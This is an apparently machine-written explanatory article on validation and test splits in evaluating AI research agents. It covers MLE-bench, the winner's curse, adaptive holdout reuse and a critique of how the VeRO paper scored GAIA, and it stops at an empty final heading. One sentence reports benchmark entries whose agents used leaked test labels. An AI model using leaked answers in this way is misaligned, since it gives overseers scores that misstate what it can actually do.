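# Validation and test splits in the evaluation of AI research agents

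## What are validation and test splits, and where does a research agent meet them?

An AI research agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that writes code, runs experiments and revises its solution with little or no human help. Evaluators often test an agent by giving it data and instructing it to train a machine learning model that predicts well on unseen data. To check whether the model does, they divide the labelled data into parts and use each part for a different purpose, a convention much older than research agents.

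Suppose a botanist has 10,000 photographs of leaves, each labelled healthy or diseased, and wants to train a model to label new ones. The botanist puts 8,000 in the training split, the data from which the model learns by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels. Another 1,000 form the validation split, which the botanist uses to compare several models, because comparing them on the training photographs would favour whichever model had memorised the most. The last 1,000 are the test split, which the botanist leaves unused until after choosing a model. The chosen model then labels the test photographs once, and the share it gets right estimates how well it will do on next year's leaves, provided they look roughly like the ones in the test split.

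The botanist needs the test photographs in the drawer, even though none of the models learned from the validation photographs either, because the botanist used the validation scores to pick the winner. A winning score chosen this way tends to be a little too high. The effect is small with three models, but a research agent doing the botanist's job may try hundreds.

### The agent's loop

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) describes the agent's work as a search through candidates, each a complete solution to the task. The following outline of the search leaves out the differences between systems.

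1. The agent proposes a candidate. It reads the task description, looks over the training data and writes a program from scratch, or it takes an earlier program and repairs or improves it. From the second round on it usually also has the earlier validation scores in front of it, so validation data already shape what it proposes.
2. The program trains a model on the training split.
3. The model predicts the labels of the validation split, and the program compares the predictions with the true labels. The result is the validation score.
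4. The agent, or the program steering its search, keeps the candidate as something to build on or drops it. This step touches no examples, only validation scores.
5. When the time runs out, the agent submits one candidate, normally the one with the best validation score. An evaluator outside the loop compares that candidate's predictions with the test labels.

The test labels are used only after the last decision, but the test inputs can be available earlier. In a Kaggle-style task, the agent has to submit predictions for every test example, so its working folder contains the unlabelled examples for the whole run.

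Step 3 leaves open who does the scoring, which matters later. AIDE, an early and widely copied agent that searches over Python scripts, does its own scoring. Each script trains a model, evaluates it and prints a score, usually from five-fold cross-validation. The script divides the labelled data into five parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, repeats this with each part held out in turn, and averages the five scores. There is therefore no fixed validation split, because every labelled example is used for training in four rounds and for validation in one. In the version that Toledo and colleagues ran, a second language model read the script's printed output and picked out the score. They also point out that candidates don't all share one scoring rule, because the step that writes or changes a candidate also defines how it is scored. The search can therefore end up ranking candidates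 against each other even when their scores come from different splits of the data or from scoring code with a bug in it.

Other designs settle the scoring before the search begins. Iris, the agent that Fu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solution-Centric Search*, built at Alibaba and elsewhere, works with a fixed "development evaluator", written F. Its validation set either comes with the task or comes out of the available data before any optimisation starts. A second function, J, is the protected criterion. If x is the solution the agent finally returns, T the time it has used and B its budget, the aim is

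maximise J(x), subject to T ≤ B.

The agent cannot evaluate J. In each round it keeps the valid candidate with the highest F, and an outside party grades the agent by computing J once, on the final x. Selecting by F therefore works only as well as F tracks J.

The scorer can also be outside the agent. *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which many agents work in parallel over several generations. An external evaluator scores every candidate on the task's own metric and gives no weight to the agent's self-assessment. This protects the search from an agent's faulty scoring code, but any data whose scores feed back into the search still serve as validation data rather than test data, whoever computes the scores.

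The same applies to agents that improve other agents, except that each example is a whole task instead of a photograph. Fu and colleagues had Iris rewrite a harness, the program of tools and instructions around a language model, for a banking-service benchmark. Iris could score its revisions on 20 development tasks, and the reported result came from 77 other tasks. For a benchmark of web research questions, the split was 50 development questions and 300 test questions.

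### MLE-bench

The standard testbed for research agents on machine learning problems is MLE-bench, which Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues released at OpenAI in October 2024. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a given dataset. The team started from 5,673 completed competitions, left out those organised by Kaggle's community, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They rated 22 of the final 75 as low in complexity (an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting training time), 38 as medium and 15 as high. The 22 low-complexity competitions are also available separately as MLE-bench Lite, because running the full set once, at 24 hours per competition, takes 1,800 hours of GPU time.

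Kaggle often keeps its test labels private even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually 10%, and left the rest for the agent. To check that a new test set resembled the original, they scored Kaggle's example submission on both. Where the original test labels had become public, as with a contest on detecting insults in online comments, they could keep the original test set. A kidney-imaging competition had eight labelled samples, and they used three as the test set. A score on three samples can hardly be more than a rough estimate, even if nobody uses them during the search.

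The agent receives labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, but no validation split. To compute a validation score, it has to hold out part of the training data itself.

During the run, the agent can send its submission file to a local server any number of times. The server checks whether the file has the right format and returns an error message if it doesn't, but gives no score. The paper calls it a "validation server", though it has nothing to do with a validation split. On Kaggle, people can often make up to five submissions a day and see a score for each on a Public leaderboard, so in this respect the agents have less information than the humans had.

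After the run, the grading code scores the submission on the test labels and finds where that score would have ranked among the human entries on the competition's Private leaderboard, which Kaggle uses for final results. Medals follow Kaggle's thresholds. Bronze goes to the top 10% in competitions with 1,000 or more teams, the top 100 places in those with 250 to 999, and the top 40% in smaller ones. The main result is the medal rate, the share of runs that reach at least bronze. These medals are simulated, and the humans earned theirs on a different test set, often with older tools.

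A medal is also a coarse measure of performance. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a contest to spot cacti in aerial photographs where 150 human teams share a perfect score of 1.0. An agent that scores 0.99996 there lands at the 87.7th percentile and gets no medal. The same paper compares two search methods. One won gold twice as often (11.8% of runs against 5.9%), but the other had a mean percentile rank 10.4 points higher. Percentile rank is the agent's simulated position on the human leaderboard, from 0 to 100. Several recent papers therefore report it alongside the medal rate or instead of it.

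In the original 2024 results, the best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview model running inside AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of competitions. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% inside AIDE, and in 4.4% and 0.8% inside two general-purpose agent programs. By August 2026, Fu and colleagues reported 64.9% for Iris with half the time per task, and Li and colleagues reported 60 medals out of 75, or 80.0%, for Praxist, against 73.3% for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code on the same tasks. This is a large increase in under two years, even without counting the entries on the benchmark's public leaderboard whose own developers note that their agents used leaked test labels. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from any particular agent design. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) note in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* that published MLE-bench results almost always differ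 in the underlying model and the hardware, rarely rest on more than three runs per task, and can differ by less than the variation between runs. They also had to repair several tasks that the benchmark's preparation scripts had set up incorrectly.

### What "held-out" means

Data are held out if they had no influence on the search or on the choice of the final solution. People often call the test split "the held-out data", but a test split that influenced either one is no longer held out.

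If the botanist had settled on a single model from the start and never looked at the validation photographs, those 1,000 photographs could serve as a test split, whatever the folder is called. If the botanist had instead tested each attempt on the photographs in the drawer and kept the model that did best, those photographs would have served as a validation split, and there would be no test split left. The same thing happens on Kaggle, where competitors can overfit to the Public leaderboard even though its labels stay secret, because they see their scores and adjust. Chan and colleagues had found submissions that overfit in this way, so they used the Private leaderboard for their medals.

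How much a split influences the work also varies. Looking at a test score once and changing nothing afterwards does no harm, but looking two hundred times and making a revision after each look can make the score unreliable. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in the company's machine learning course, says that validation and test sets "wear out" with repeated use, so reliable evaluation eventually needs fresh data.

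The influence can also come from outside the run. A developer who tries ten versions of an agent on the 75 competitions and publishes the best one has used the test splits to choose between agents, even if no agent saw a test score. Chan and colleagues anticipated this and supplied seven extra competitions for development work. A harder problem is that most of the new test sets come from data that Kaggle had already published with labels, so a language model may have been trained on the answers. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-4o by measuring how familiar the model was with each competition and by rewriting the task descriptions to disguise them, and found no systematic effect on its scores. They don't guarantee the same for later models, including the much later ones in use now.

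### Three scores for one run

In the leaf example, suppose the botanist (or an agent in the botanist's place) tried three candidates, and someone later took the test photographs out of the drawer and scored all three on them, including the two rejected ones.

| Candidate | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 91.0% | 91.5% |
| Large model | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Small model, extra rotated photographs | 92.0% | 92.5% |

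The agent submits the large model because it scores best on validation data, at 93.0%. The agent has this score when it stops, and would report it if asked how well it had done. The model's test score, 91.0%, is the fair estimate of how good the submission is. The difference of 2.0 points is the validation-test gap for this one candidate.

The best test score among the candidates is 92.5%, from a model the agent did not submit. The selection loss is the 1.5-point difference between that score and the submission's 91.0%. Selection loss and the gap between validation and test scores can each occur without the other. If every validation score were exactly two points too high, every candidate would have a two-point gap, but the agent would still pick the best one.

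Experimenters can measure the selection loss without breaking the separation if they save every candidate and grade them all after the run. Brilliantov and colleagues do this with an agent that can register many submissions during a run but never receives a test score for any of them. They report two results for the same runs. "Self-selection" takes the submission with the best validation score, and "oracle selection" takes the one with the best test score. On 14 MLE-bench tasks, their basic agent won medals in 55.7% of runs with self-selection and 60.4% with oracle selection. The agent could achieve only the self-selection result by itself, because oracle selection requires the test labels. The oracle figure, too, will tend to be a little high, because the submissions are chosen by their test scores.

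## Why does the best validation score overstate performance?

In the leaf example, the large model had the highest validation score, 93.0%, but scored 91.0% on the test photographs. A drop like this is expected even when both splits come from the same source and nobody has made a mistake, because the winner is chosen for having the highest of several noisy scores.

### The luckiest of 100 candidates

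A validation score has two parts:

score = true performance + noise

A candidate's true performance is the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of similar examples. Its validation score also includes noise, which comes from the particular examples in the validation split. A different random draw might have included a few more easy photographs and produced a higher score. For a single candidate picked without looking at its score, this noise averages out to zero across random draws.

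The best validation score overstates performance on average because a candidate can come first by being good or by having favourable noise, and choosing the highest score favours both. The winner's noise is therefore positive on average. Statisticians call this average the selection bias, or the winner's curse.

Suppose an agent produces 100 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 80%, so that there is nothing to choose between them. The typical size of the noise is the standard error, which for a true accuracy p and n validation examples is

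√(p(1 − p)/n).

If 100 candidate models each have a true accuracy of 80% and are scored on 500 validation examples, the standard error of each score is about 1.8 points. If the noise is also independent between candidates and roughly normal, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, at about 84.5%.

With 5,000 validation examples, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points and the overstatement to about 1.4. The number of candidates matters less than the number of examples:

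| Candidates tried | Expected best score, 500 examples | Expected best score, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| 100 | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| 1,000 | 85.8% | 81.8% |

With a validation split of 500 examples, the best score among ten candidates overstates performance by 2.8 points, and the best among 1,000 overstates it by only 5.8. Cutting a search from 1,000 candidates to 100 therefore reduces the overstatement much less than making the validation split ten times larger.

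The best validation score can greatly overstate performance when the validation set is very small. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a small, fixed validation set. Hu and Tang then compared the final instruction's score on that set with its accuracy on 600 examples not used in the search. The validation score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 validation examples and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

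### Similar candidates and unequal ones

The figure of 84.5% assumes independent noise, but an agent usually scores its candidates on the same examples. If the validation split happens to contain many blurred photographs, all the scores suffer together. This shared noise can't help one candidate beat another. Only the part of the noise that differs between candidates affects who wins. If ρ is the correlation between the noise of any two candidates, the differing part makes up a share 1 − ρ of the variance, and

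expected overstatement ≈ c × standard error × √(1 − ρ),

where c is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution (about 1.0 for 4 candidates, 1.8 for 16 and 2.5 for 100). With ρ = 0.75 the last factor is 0.5, so the overstatement in the example halves, from 4.5 points to about 2.2. The shared noise can still make the winning score wrong in any one run, but it pushes the score down as often as up.

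Many of a research agent's candidates are variants of one script, so a fairly high correlation between the noise in their validation scores is plausible. Hu and Tang measured something close to this for rewritten instructions. In each rewrite's measured gain over the current instruction, 44 to 60% of the noise variance was specific to that rewrite, which would multiply the bias by 0.66 to 0.77 compared with independent noise. The correlation should be lower when each candidate makes its own random split, as scripts in AIDE can do.

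Real candidates also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and e the standard deviation of the noise. If both follow normal curves and the noise is independent, the share of a candidate's measured lead over the average candidate that is real is, on average,

s²/(s² + e²).

Animal breeders have long used the same ratio to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will pass to its offspring. Suppose the 100 candidates' true accuracies spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about the same as the noise on 500 examples. Then half of the best candidate's lead over the average is real. Its expected score is 86.4% and its true accuracy is about 83.2%, so the score overstates performance by 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when all candidates are equally accurate. Hu and Tang's candidates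 were often much closer to the case where the lead is entirely luck. When they picked winners on 16 examples, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead held up on other data, depending on the model and task.

### A bound for candidates fixed in advance

These are averages, and an evaluator may want a guarantee. One exists if all k candidates are complete before anyone scores them. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its score on n examples misses the truth by t or more to at most 2e^(−2nt²). The probability that at least one of k scores misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for t gives the margin

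√(ln(2k/δ)/2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k scores lie within this margin of the truth. That includes the winner's score, whatever rule picked the winner. For δ = 0.05 the margins are:

| Candidates fixed in advance | 500 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 9.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 10,000 | 11.4 points | 3.6 points |

The margin for 100 candidates on 500 examples is about twice the expected overstatement of 4.5 points. It is wider because it must hold at least 95% of the time, for any true accuracy and any correlation between candidates. It grows very slowly with the number of candidates.

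The same margin limits the selection loss. If no score is wrong by more than 2.9 points, the winner can't be more than 5.8 points worse than the best candidate. *Agentic Distributional Regression* (2026) contains a related theorem for agents that write statistical models. The agent may search without limit on one sample, and the winner is then chosen from its finished candidates using an independent validation sample. The winner is nearly as good as the best of them, with a gap that grows only with the logarithm of their number. But the theorem does not cover agents that use validation scores to propose new models, as the paper's own agents do with their cross-validation scores.

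### When earlier scores shape later candidates

Multiplying by k works only if the list of candidates doesn't depend on the validation data. A research agent's list normally does, because the agent reads its earlier validation scores before it writes the next candidate.

An agent might change the model's architecture when the last validation score went up and its training data when the score went down. If everything else is fixed, there is one possible first candidate, two possible second ones and four possible third ones. After 20 rounds, the agent has trained 20 of about a million possible candidates, and noise in the validation scores helped determine which 20. The bound still holds if k counts all the possible candidates, but on 5,000 examples this raises the margin from 2.6 percentage points to 4.2.

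Agents usually get the score itself, however, and accuracy on 5,000 examples can take 5,001 different values. If every value can lead to a different next step, the margin is about 13 points after 20 rounds and 29 points after 100. Margins that wide are useless as a guarantee, though the score's actual error may be smaller. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses feedback of one bit per submission, which keeps the number of possible sequences of steps manageable.

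Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that the actual error can be large too. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 variables, and filled everything with random numbers. The labels were coin flips, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simple program then did what a data analyst might do:

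1. It measured how strongly each variable correlated with the labels, once on the training set and once on the holdout set.
2. It kept the variables whose two correlations had the same sign and were both larger than chance would typically produce.
3. From these it took the 500 with the strongest training correlations and combined them into a classifier by a kind of vote.
4. It measured the classifier's accuracy on the same holdout set.

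The holdout accuracy was above 63%, while accuracy on fresh data stayed at about 50%. A variable that survives step 2 has, by chance, an average correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels, which is far too weak to matter alone. Across 500 variables, these correlations add up to about 7.6, against a standard deviation of about √500, or 22.4. A normally distributed vote with that mean and standard deviation is correct about 63% of the time, which explains the holdout accuracy.

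The program used the holdout set only to check variables and to score the resulting classifier once. If it had instead scored 10,001 classifiers fixed in advance, the bound would have put every error within about 2.5 points, with 95% confidence, but the actual error was 13 points. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation wouldn't have solved the problem, because it would still have used the same data to choose the variables and to judge the classifier.

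The amount of data needed can also rise sharply when questions depend on earlier answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in their overview, *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, that the sample needed to answer m questions accurately grows with the logarithm of m if the questions are fixed in advance. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 then takes about twice the data. If each question can depend on earlier answers, and the answers are plain averages over the sample, the sample needed can grow in proportion to m, so the same increase in questions can take 100 times the data.

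They also proposed a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. When the analyst submits a model, Thresholdout compares the model's average scores on the training and holdout sets. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout examples. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the coin-flip experiment, this kept the program from overfitting to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the true accuracy.

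The coin-flip program is close to a worst case, since it combines hundreds of lucky accidents. People who reuse a holdout set seem to overfit to it much less. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although participants had repeatedly checked their progress against the public data. One explanation, which Bertran and colleagues take from earlier work, is that competitors' models make very similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct candidates than the number of submissions suggests.

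Research agents may not be as harmless. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) describes them as a new, high-capacity case of the same problem, because an agent can change its hypotheses, code and even data in response to one validation signal.

### Evidence from ordinary model selection

Machine learning researchers encountered selection bias in hyperparameter tuning long before they had agents. Hyperparameters are settings outside the main training step, such as how strongly to penalise complicated models. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) examines what happens when a program repeatedly adjusts these settings to improve a cross-validation score.

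They generated 1,000 small datasets of 64 examples each from a known source, so that they could also calculate the true error. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose again. The program found better settings during those early steps, but afterwards it was mostly fitting chance patterns in the 64 examples. A long search can therefore make the chosen model worse as well as inflate its score.

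Cawley and Talbot then compared two versions of a classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version had one setting for how quickly similarity between examples falls off with distance, while the flexible version had a separate setting for each input variable. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it would do at least as well. But it was significantly worse on most of the datasets and significantly better on only one. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible version had the better cross-validation score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. Having more settings to adjust made it easier to fit noise during tuning. An agent that can rewrite its whole program can change far more than the settings in either version.

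Cawley and Talbot also measured how much careless evaluation can bias error estimates. Some researchers tune their settings once on all the data and only then split it to estimate the error. This made the error look too low on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, although the classifier had only two settings to tune. The bias was often as large as the difference between competing methods. A different shortcut, reusing settings tuned on the first few splits, favoured some methods more than others. When they applied it to one of three classifiers, that classifier appeared significantly better than the other two, although all three performed similarly under proper evaluation.

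Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked at how often tuning ends with the wrong choice. At any point in a search, the leader is the configuration with the best validation score so far. Overtuning occurs when the current leader has a higher test error than an earlier leader. To compare tasks, they divide the increase in test error since the best earlier leader by the largest improvement any leader made over the starting configuration, with both measured on test error. If the error began at 20%, an earlier leader reached 15% and the final one has 16%, the relative overtuning is 1/5, or 0.2. A value above 1 means the final configuration has a higher test error than the starting one.

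They reanalysed seven large published studies that had recorded both validation and test performance. They left out runs in which tuning had barely improved the test result (38.5% of the total), because the ratio becomes unstable there. In the remaining runs:

- about 60% showed no overtuning;
- about 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1;
- about 10% were above 1, so the search would have done better to keep its first configuration.

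Overtuning varied widely around the average. One study had almost none, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs, and more than 15% lost all their progress. These searches tried configurations at random or from a fixed grid, so the scores did not influence which configurations were tried next, and picking the best of the noisy scores was enough to cause overtuning.

Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to 14,400 runs from one of the studies, each with 500 random configurations, to find out what makes overtuning more likely. Going from 500 examples to 5,000 cut the odds of any overtuning by about 47%. Replacing a single validation split with five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, cut them by about 38%. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision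 trees, as for a simple linear model.

A separate comparison covered optimisers that use earlier scores to choose the next configuration. These overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. Adaptive search is therefore not always worse than random search in practice, even though the simple guarantee does not apply to it.

### A wrong number and a wrong choice

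Selection bias makes the reported number too high. Selection loss means that the agent submits a worse candidate than it could have. The same noise causes both, but they can differ greatly in size, as three versions of the 100-candidate example show:

| True accuracies of the 100 candidates | Validation examples | Winner's validation score | Winner's true accuracy | Best true accuracy | Selection bias | Selection loss |
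|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80% | 500 | 84.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0 |
| Spread around 80% | 500 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 84.5% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Spread around 80% | 5,000 | 84.7% | 84.3% | 84.5% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When all candidates are equally good, the winner's score is badly inflated, but choosing that candidate does no harm. When they differ, the agent also loses 1.3 points by missing the best one. An agent can pass over a better candidate even when the winner's score is exactly right, if the better candidate's score came out too low.

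A fresh test split corrects the overestimate. In the second row, it would give an estimate of 83.2% on average instead of 86.4%. But it doesn't change which candidate the agent submitted, so the better one, at 84.5%, stays unused. Switching to the candidate with the best test score would turn the test split into another validation split. More validation data, as in the third row, reduces both the overestimate and the loss from submitting a weaker candidate.

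Schneider and colleagues found a case where the gap between validation and test scores grew while the selection loss shrank. A search normally scores every configuration on the same validation split, but in some of their runs the program drew a new random split for each configuration. With a single split per configuration and performance measured by ROC AUC, a ranking measure that normally runs from 0.5 to 1, this widened the final gap by about 0.055. The selection loss fell by about 0.006, so the choices were slightly better. The wider gap fits the formula with √(1 − ρ), since separate splits make the noise less correlated.

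A lucky score can also affect the rest of a search. If a mediocre candidate gets an inflated score early on, later candidates have to beat that score, and a better one with ordinary luck may fail. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data are consistent with it, though they didn't isolate it as a cause. More accurate scores don't help much if the search hasn't produced a better candidate to choose. In their experiments, larger selection sets reduced the inflation on both the question-classification and maths tasks, but led to better final instructions only on question classification.

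A final score from a fresh test split is still inexact. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused examples, the average bias in the measured improvement disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

Judging one submission is also different from judging the agent that produced it. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose to judge the agent by how well the result of its search would perform on fresh data, averaged over repeated runs with a given budget. That average includes the selection loss, because an agent that finds an excellent model but submits a mediocre one gets credit only for the mediocre one.

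## What goes wrong when some tasks are scored on validation data and others on test data?

A benchmark for research agents usually contains several tasks, and papers usually report an agent's average score across them. In some benchmarks, some tasks are scored on test data that played no part in the search, and others on the validation data used to select the final solution. As the previous section explained, scores on the data used for selection tend to be too high. When they are, the average is also too high, by an amount that can differ from agent to agent.

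### Why suites mix splits

Tasks are often scored on validation data because their test labels are secret. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions for general-purpose AI assistants, most of which take some web browsing, file reading or calculation to answer. It published the answers to 166 questions and kept the other 300 answers private so that a public leaderboard could score submissions. Anyone who wants to score an agent on their own computer can use only the questions with public answers, and many people do. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which compares agents and language models across many benchmarks, uses GAIA's public validation set.

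Other datasets are too small to divide into three splits. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult science questions. If 100 of them form a test split, an evaluator has to either use the remaining 98 for both development and selection or divide them into two very small sets.

Researchers also reuse the splits of earlier papers so that they can compare results. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) reused the training and test tasks of an earlier coding experiment, which had no validation split, but created validation splits for two of its other domains.

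### How far the average moves

Suppose a suite has K tasks, and k of them get their score from data that also served to choose the final candidate. If the selection bias is b points on each of those k tasks and zero on the others, the total rises by kb points and the average by

kb/K.

Take a suite of 20 tasks with 8 scored in this way, and two agents:

| | True average | Bias on the 8 tasks | Rise in the average | Reported average |
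|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50.0 | 6 | 2.4 | 52.4 |
| Agent B | 51.0 | 1 | 0.4 | 51.4 |

Agent A appears to be one point better than agent B when it is actually one point worse. In general, the worse agent ranks higher when k/K times the difference between the two agents' biases is larger than the true difference between the agents. Here that product is 0.4 × 5, or 2 points, and the true difference is 1 point. If both agents had the same bias, both averages would rise by the same amount and the order would be correct.

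Agents that search in different ways are unlikely to have equal biases, because the bias grows with the number of candidates. An agent can therefore score higher on a mixed suite by searching longer, even when the extra candidates are no better.

Selection bias also inflates reported gains on tasks scored on validation data. An agent's starting version wasn't chosen for its validation score, so that score has no selection bias, and all of the final version's bias counts as improvement. Tasks scored on a separate test split don't have this problem. Researchers might therefore conclude that their method works better on some kinds of task than on others, when the only difference is how the tasks were scored.

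The bias can be much larger than 6 points if the agent also writes its own validation tasks. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) examines a system that builds AI agents, writes a benchmark for each one and keeps a new version only if it scores higher on that benchmark. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the builder, the mean gain was 16.9 points on the self-written benchmarks but only 3.2 on the external one. If 8 of the 20 tasks in a suite had that 13.7-point error, the suite's average gain would be about 5.5 points too high. Selection probably explains only part of the gap, because the self-written tasks may also be easier than the external ones. Across all the models tested, 65% of builds reached a near-perfect score on their own tasks.

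### Other differences between the splits

Validation and test splits can also differ in difficulty, size and how widely their answers have spread, so a mixed average isn't always too high. If a task's validation questions are 5 points harder than its test questions and selection bias adds 3 points, the task's score is 2 points lower than it would have been on test data.

A difference in difficulty tends to move every agent's score in the same direction, so it affects the average more than the ranking. Public validation answers can affect the ranking, because a newer language model may have trained on web pages that contain them, and an agent that can browse the web may find them during the run. Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* page includes a request not to reshare the questions in a form that web crawlers can read.

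*JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) reports that a system from JD.com answered 75.2% of GAIA's validation questions correctly and 67.1% of its private test questions. The developers had compared six arrangements of agents, several language models and four search settings on the validation questions, and the final system uses the best-scoring options, so selection could well explain some of the 8.1-point drop. The test questions may also be harder. Chance may contribute too, since the difference has a standard error of about 4.3 points (3.4 for the 165 validation questions and 2.7 for the 300 test questions). Whatever the cause, an average that includes the validation score is not comparable with one that includes the test score.

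### VeRO, task by task

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *VeRO*, studied how well coding agents can improve other agents. In their main experiment, a coding agent called the optimiser edits the prompts, tools and code of a target agent that runs on the model GPT-4.1 mini. The optimiser has a budget of eight evaluations, and each version it saves is a candidate. The suite has five tasks, with these splits:

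| Task | Training | Validation | Test | Data that picked the winner | Data behind the reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 59 | 60 | 486 | Validation | Test |
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service) | 100 | 20 | 115 | Validation | Test |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 46 | 45 | 80 | Validation | Test |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 98 | None | 100 | Training | Test |
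| GAIA (multi-step questions) | 50 | 87 | None | Validation | Apparently the same validation split |

MATH, TAU-Bench and SimpleQA follow the usual pattern of choosing a version on validation data and reporting its score on test data. The validation split for TAU-Bench is so small that a single task changes the score by 5 points, so a weaker version may easily outscore the best one the optimiser found. This makes the choice less reliable, but it doesn't inflate the reported score, which comes from 115 other tasks.

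On GPQA too, the optimiser studies its mistakes on the 98 training questions, and scores on the same questions then determine which version wins. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting but accept it, because splitting the 98 questions again would leave too few for each scientific field. The 100 test questions still give a fair score for the winning version.

For GAIA, though, the same 87 validation questions seem to have both picked the winning version and scored it, which would mean they were not held out. Ursekar and colleagues don't state this directly, but three passages in their paper are hard to read any other way. Their general rule is to pick the version with the best validation score in each run, and GPQA is the only exception they name. An appendix then describes GAIA's 87 validation questions as the held-out evaluation split. In a later experiment, they evaluate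 the winning version again on test data "where available, validation otherwise".

In one of the paper's MATH runs, the validation score rose from 78% to 92%, or about eight more correct answers out of 60, but the test score did not improve. If MATH had been scored on validation data, as GAIA was, this run would have counted as a gain of 14 points.

#### Where the 87 questions came from

Ursekar and colleagues describe GAIA's public release as a training split of 165 questions and a validation split of 87, with a private test split. This doesn't match GAIA. Mialon and colleagues released a single set with answers and no training split, and the download page at Hugging Face likewise has only a public validation split and a test split with private answers. The supposed training split of 165 questions is almost certainly the public validation split. (The GAIA paper gives its size as 166, but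 later papers count 165.)

Ursekar and colleagues removed the questions that needed image or audio processing, which left 137, and used 50 of these for optimisation. That leaves exactly 87, so their 87-question "validation split" seems to be the rest of the same public set. If so, the 50 and the 87 don't overlap, but scores on the 87 text-only questions are not comparable with other papers' results on the full validation split.

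#### The reported gains

The best average in the main experiment came from VeRO's own coding agent in its default configuration, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores after optimisation are averages over three runs:

| Task | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 7% | 26% | 19 |
| TAU-Bench Retail | 38% | 55% | 17 |
| SimpleQA | 61% | 73% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60% | 64% | 4 |
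| MATH | 87% | 86% | −1 |

GAIA has the largest gain and is the only task without a separate test score. The average gain is about 10 points with GAIA and 8 without it.

Most of GAIA's 19-point gain is probably real, because a rough calculation puts the selection bias at only about 3 to 6 points. If a version's true score is 20%, the standard error on 87 questions is √(0.2 × 0.8/87), or about 4.3 points. The optimiser can compare at most eight versions within its budget. If all eight were equally good and their noise were independent, the winner's score would be about 6 points too high on average. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, it would be about 3 points too high.

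Ursekar and colleagues' main conclusion is also fairly safe. They found that optimisation helps on tasks where the target agent uses tools but does little for mathematics and science questions. Results on TAU-Bench and SimpleQA, which both have separate test data, support this.

The comparisons between optimisers depend more on GAIA. VeRO's default configuration averages 61% over the five tasks, against 59% for a configuration that runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and delegates work to sub-agents. Without GAIA, both average about 70%. GEPA, an existing method that Ursekar and colleagues restricted to changing prompts, tool descriptions and settings, averages 54%. A version of VeRO's own agent with the same restrictions also averages 54%, and the paper cites this agreement as a sign that such changes can bring only limited improvement. Without GAIA, GEPA averages 62.0% and the restricted agent 64.8%,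 compared with 61.5% before any optimisation. Nearly all of GEPA's average gain therefore comes from GAIA. These differences may be genuine, but the suite has no clean GAIA score to check them against.

#### The budget experiment

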